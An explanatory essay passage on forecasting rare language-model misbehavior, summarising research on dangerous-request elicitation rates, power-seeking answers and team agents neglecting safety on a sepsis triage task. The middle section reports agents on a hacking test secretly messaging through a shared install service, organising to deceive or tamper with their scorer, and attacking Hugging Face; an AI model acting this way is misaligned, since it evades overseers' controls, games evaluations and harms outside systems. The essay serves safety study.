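In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test prompt, how often the model would produce the unwanted behavior if someone sent that prompt many times. This elicitation probability can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then measure how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend to more prompts than they tested.

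The trend has a simple form. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest expected probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behavior 0.01 percent of the time, and the worst in 1,000 produces it 0.1 percent of the time. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues from there:

| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
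|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the highest probability | −4 | −3 | −2.25 | −1.69 | −1.27 |
| Highest probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |

The first two columns are measurements and the rest are forecasts. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests on 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the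 probabilities were very small, so the errors in percentage points were small too.

The direction of the errors matters for safety because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

It did better on a second problem, forecasting whether some instruction from a business customer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no test had yet made the model more likely than not to choose such an answer, which is when forecasts are most useful.

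A developer could allow for these errors with a safety margin, for example by requiring the forecast rate to be at most one-fiftieth of the acceptable rate. But the largest deployment in the experiments was no more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts after release would be of the same kind as those in the test, but attackers change their methods when one fails, and people find new uses for a model as it improves.

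### When agents work together

Forecasts of this kind assume that one use of a model does not affect another. This is reasonable when people use a chatbot separately, but not when agents can pass on what they have learned. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this sharing can matter.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents, many of which had accidentally been given impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software. One agent set up a message board there,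 and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours.

About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours they could produce the right answer to any task. But they mistakenly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they organized larger projects to deceive it or tamper with it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort mainly as a way to learn how the scorer worked.

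A test of a single agent probably would not have revealed any of this. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, and many others would join if they found it. A test with 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of producing a board, and a run with 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. The agent that sets up the board also changes what the others do, so the harm can grow much faster than the number of agents.

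The investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Most of the activity came from an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Limits that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this prototype.

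Teams can behave differently from individuals even when nobody cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least

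(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The model therefore had to choose between the goals. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, typically in about 30 runs each.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |
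| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 points |

On this task, more capable models had larger gaps, but on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave on one task from results on another, or from results with single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part of the work. Neither reviewing one another's work nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one agent with authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program. It brought the teams back to the level of a single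 agent, both on average and in the worst runs.

That remedy is a reason for some optimism, because a developer can specify how a team is organized. An operating envelope for agents could include the number of agents, the channels between them and who is responsible for what, and testers could study those conditions directly. The Hugging Face agents show the difficulty, since OpenAI had specified that they would have no channel between them.

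### The evidence for continuity

Models have usually behaved in use much as they did in tests, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The failures of 2026 were also less sudden than they first seemed. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

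However, the earlier signs did not make the attack predictable in any useful sense, since it surprised one of the three investigators, who studies these risks professionally. The investigator's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its August 2026 risk report, which cautions that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The caution is reasonable, because the record of continuity is shorter than it looks. Millions of people may have used a model, but for the question of whether the next model will behave like the last, each model counts once. If ten successive models had all behaved in use as they did in tests, and each was an independent trial with the same chance of a surprise, that chance could still be as high as

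1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 percent

at 95 percent confidence. Models that share a training method are not really independent trials, which makes continuity more likely while the method stays the same and tells a developer less about what will happen when it changes.

Gao and colleagues gave a similar warning about their smooth curves for reward hacking. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and said the curves might not hold for models that could. Four years later, agents at OpenAI were running experiments to find out how their scorer worked. This behavior is outside the conditions in which Gao and colleagues measured their curves. It is not yet the sharp left turn that Soares predicts, since Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

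Models that are never released also lack evidence from public use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an internal model it has no plans to release. For such a model, as for OpenAI's prototype, a developer can judge whether behavior has changed only from its own tests and its staff's experience.
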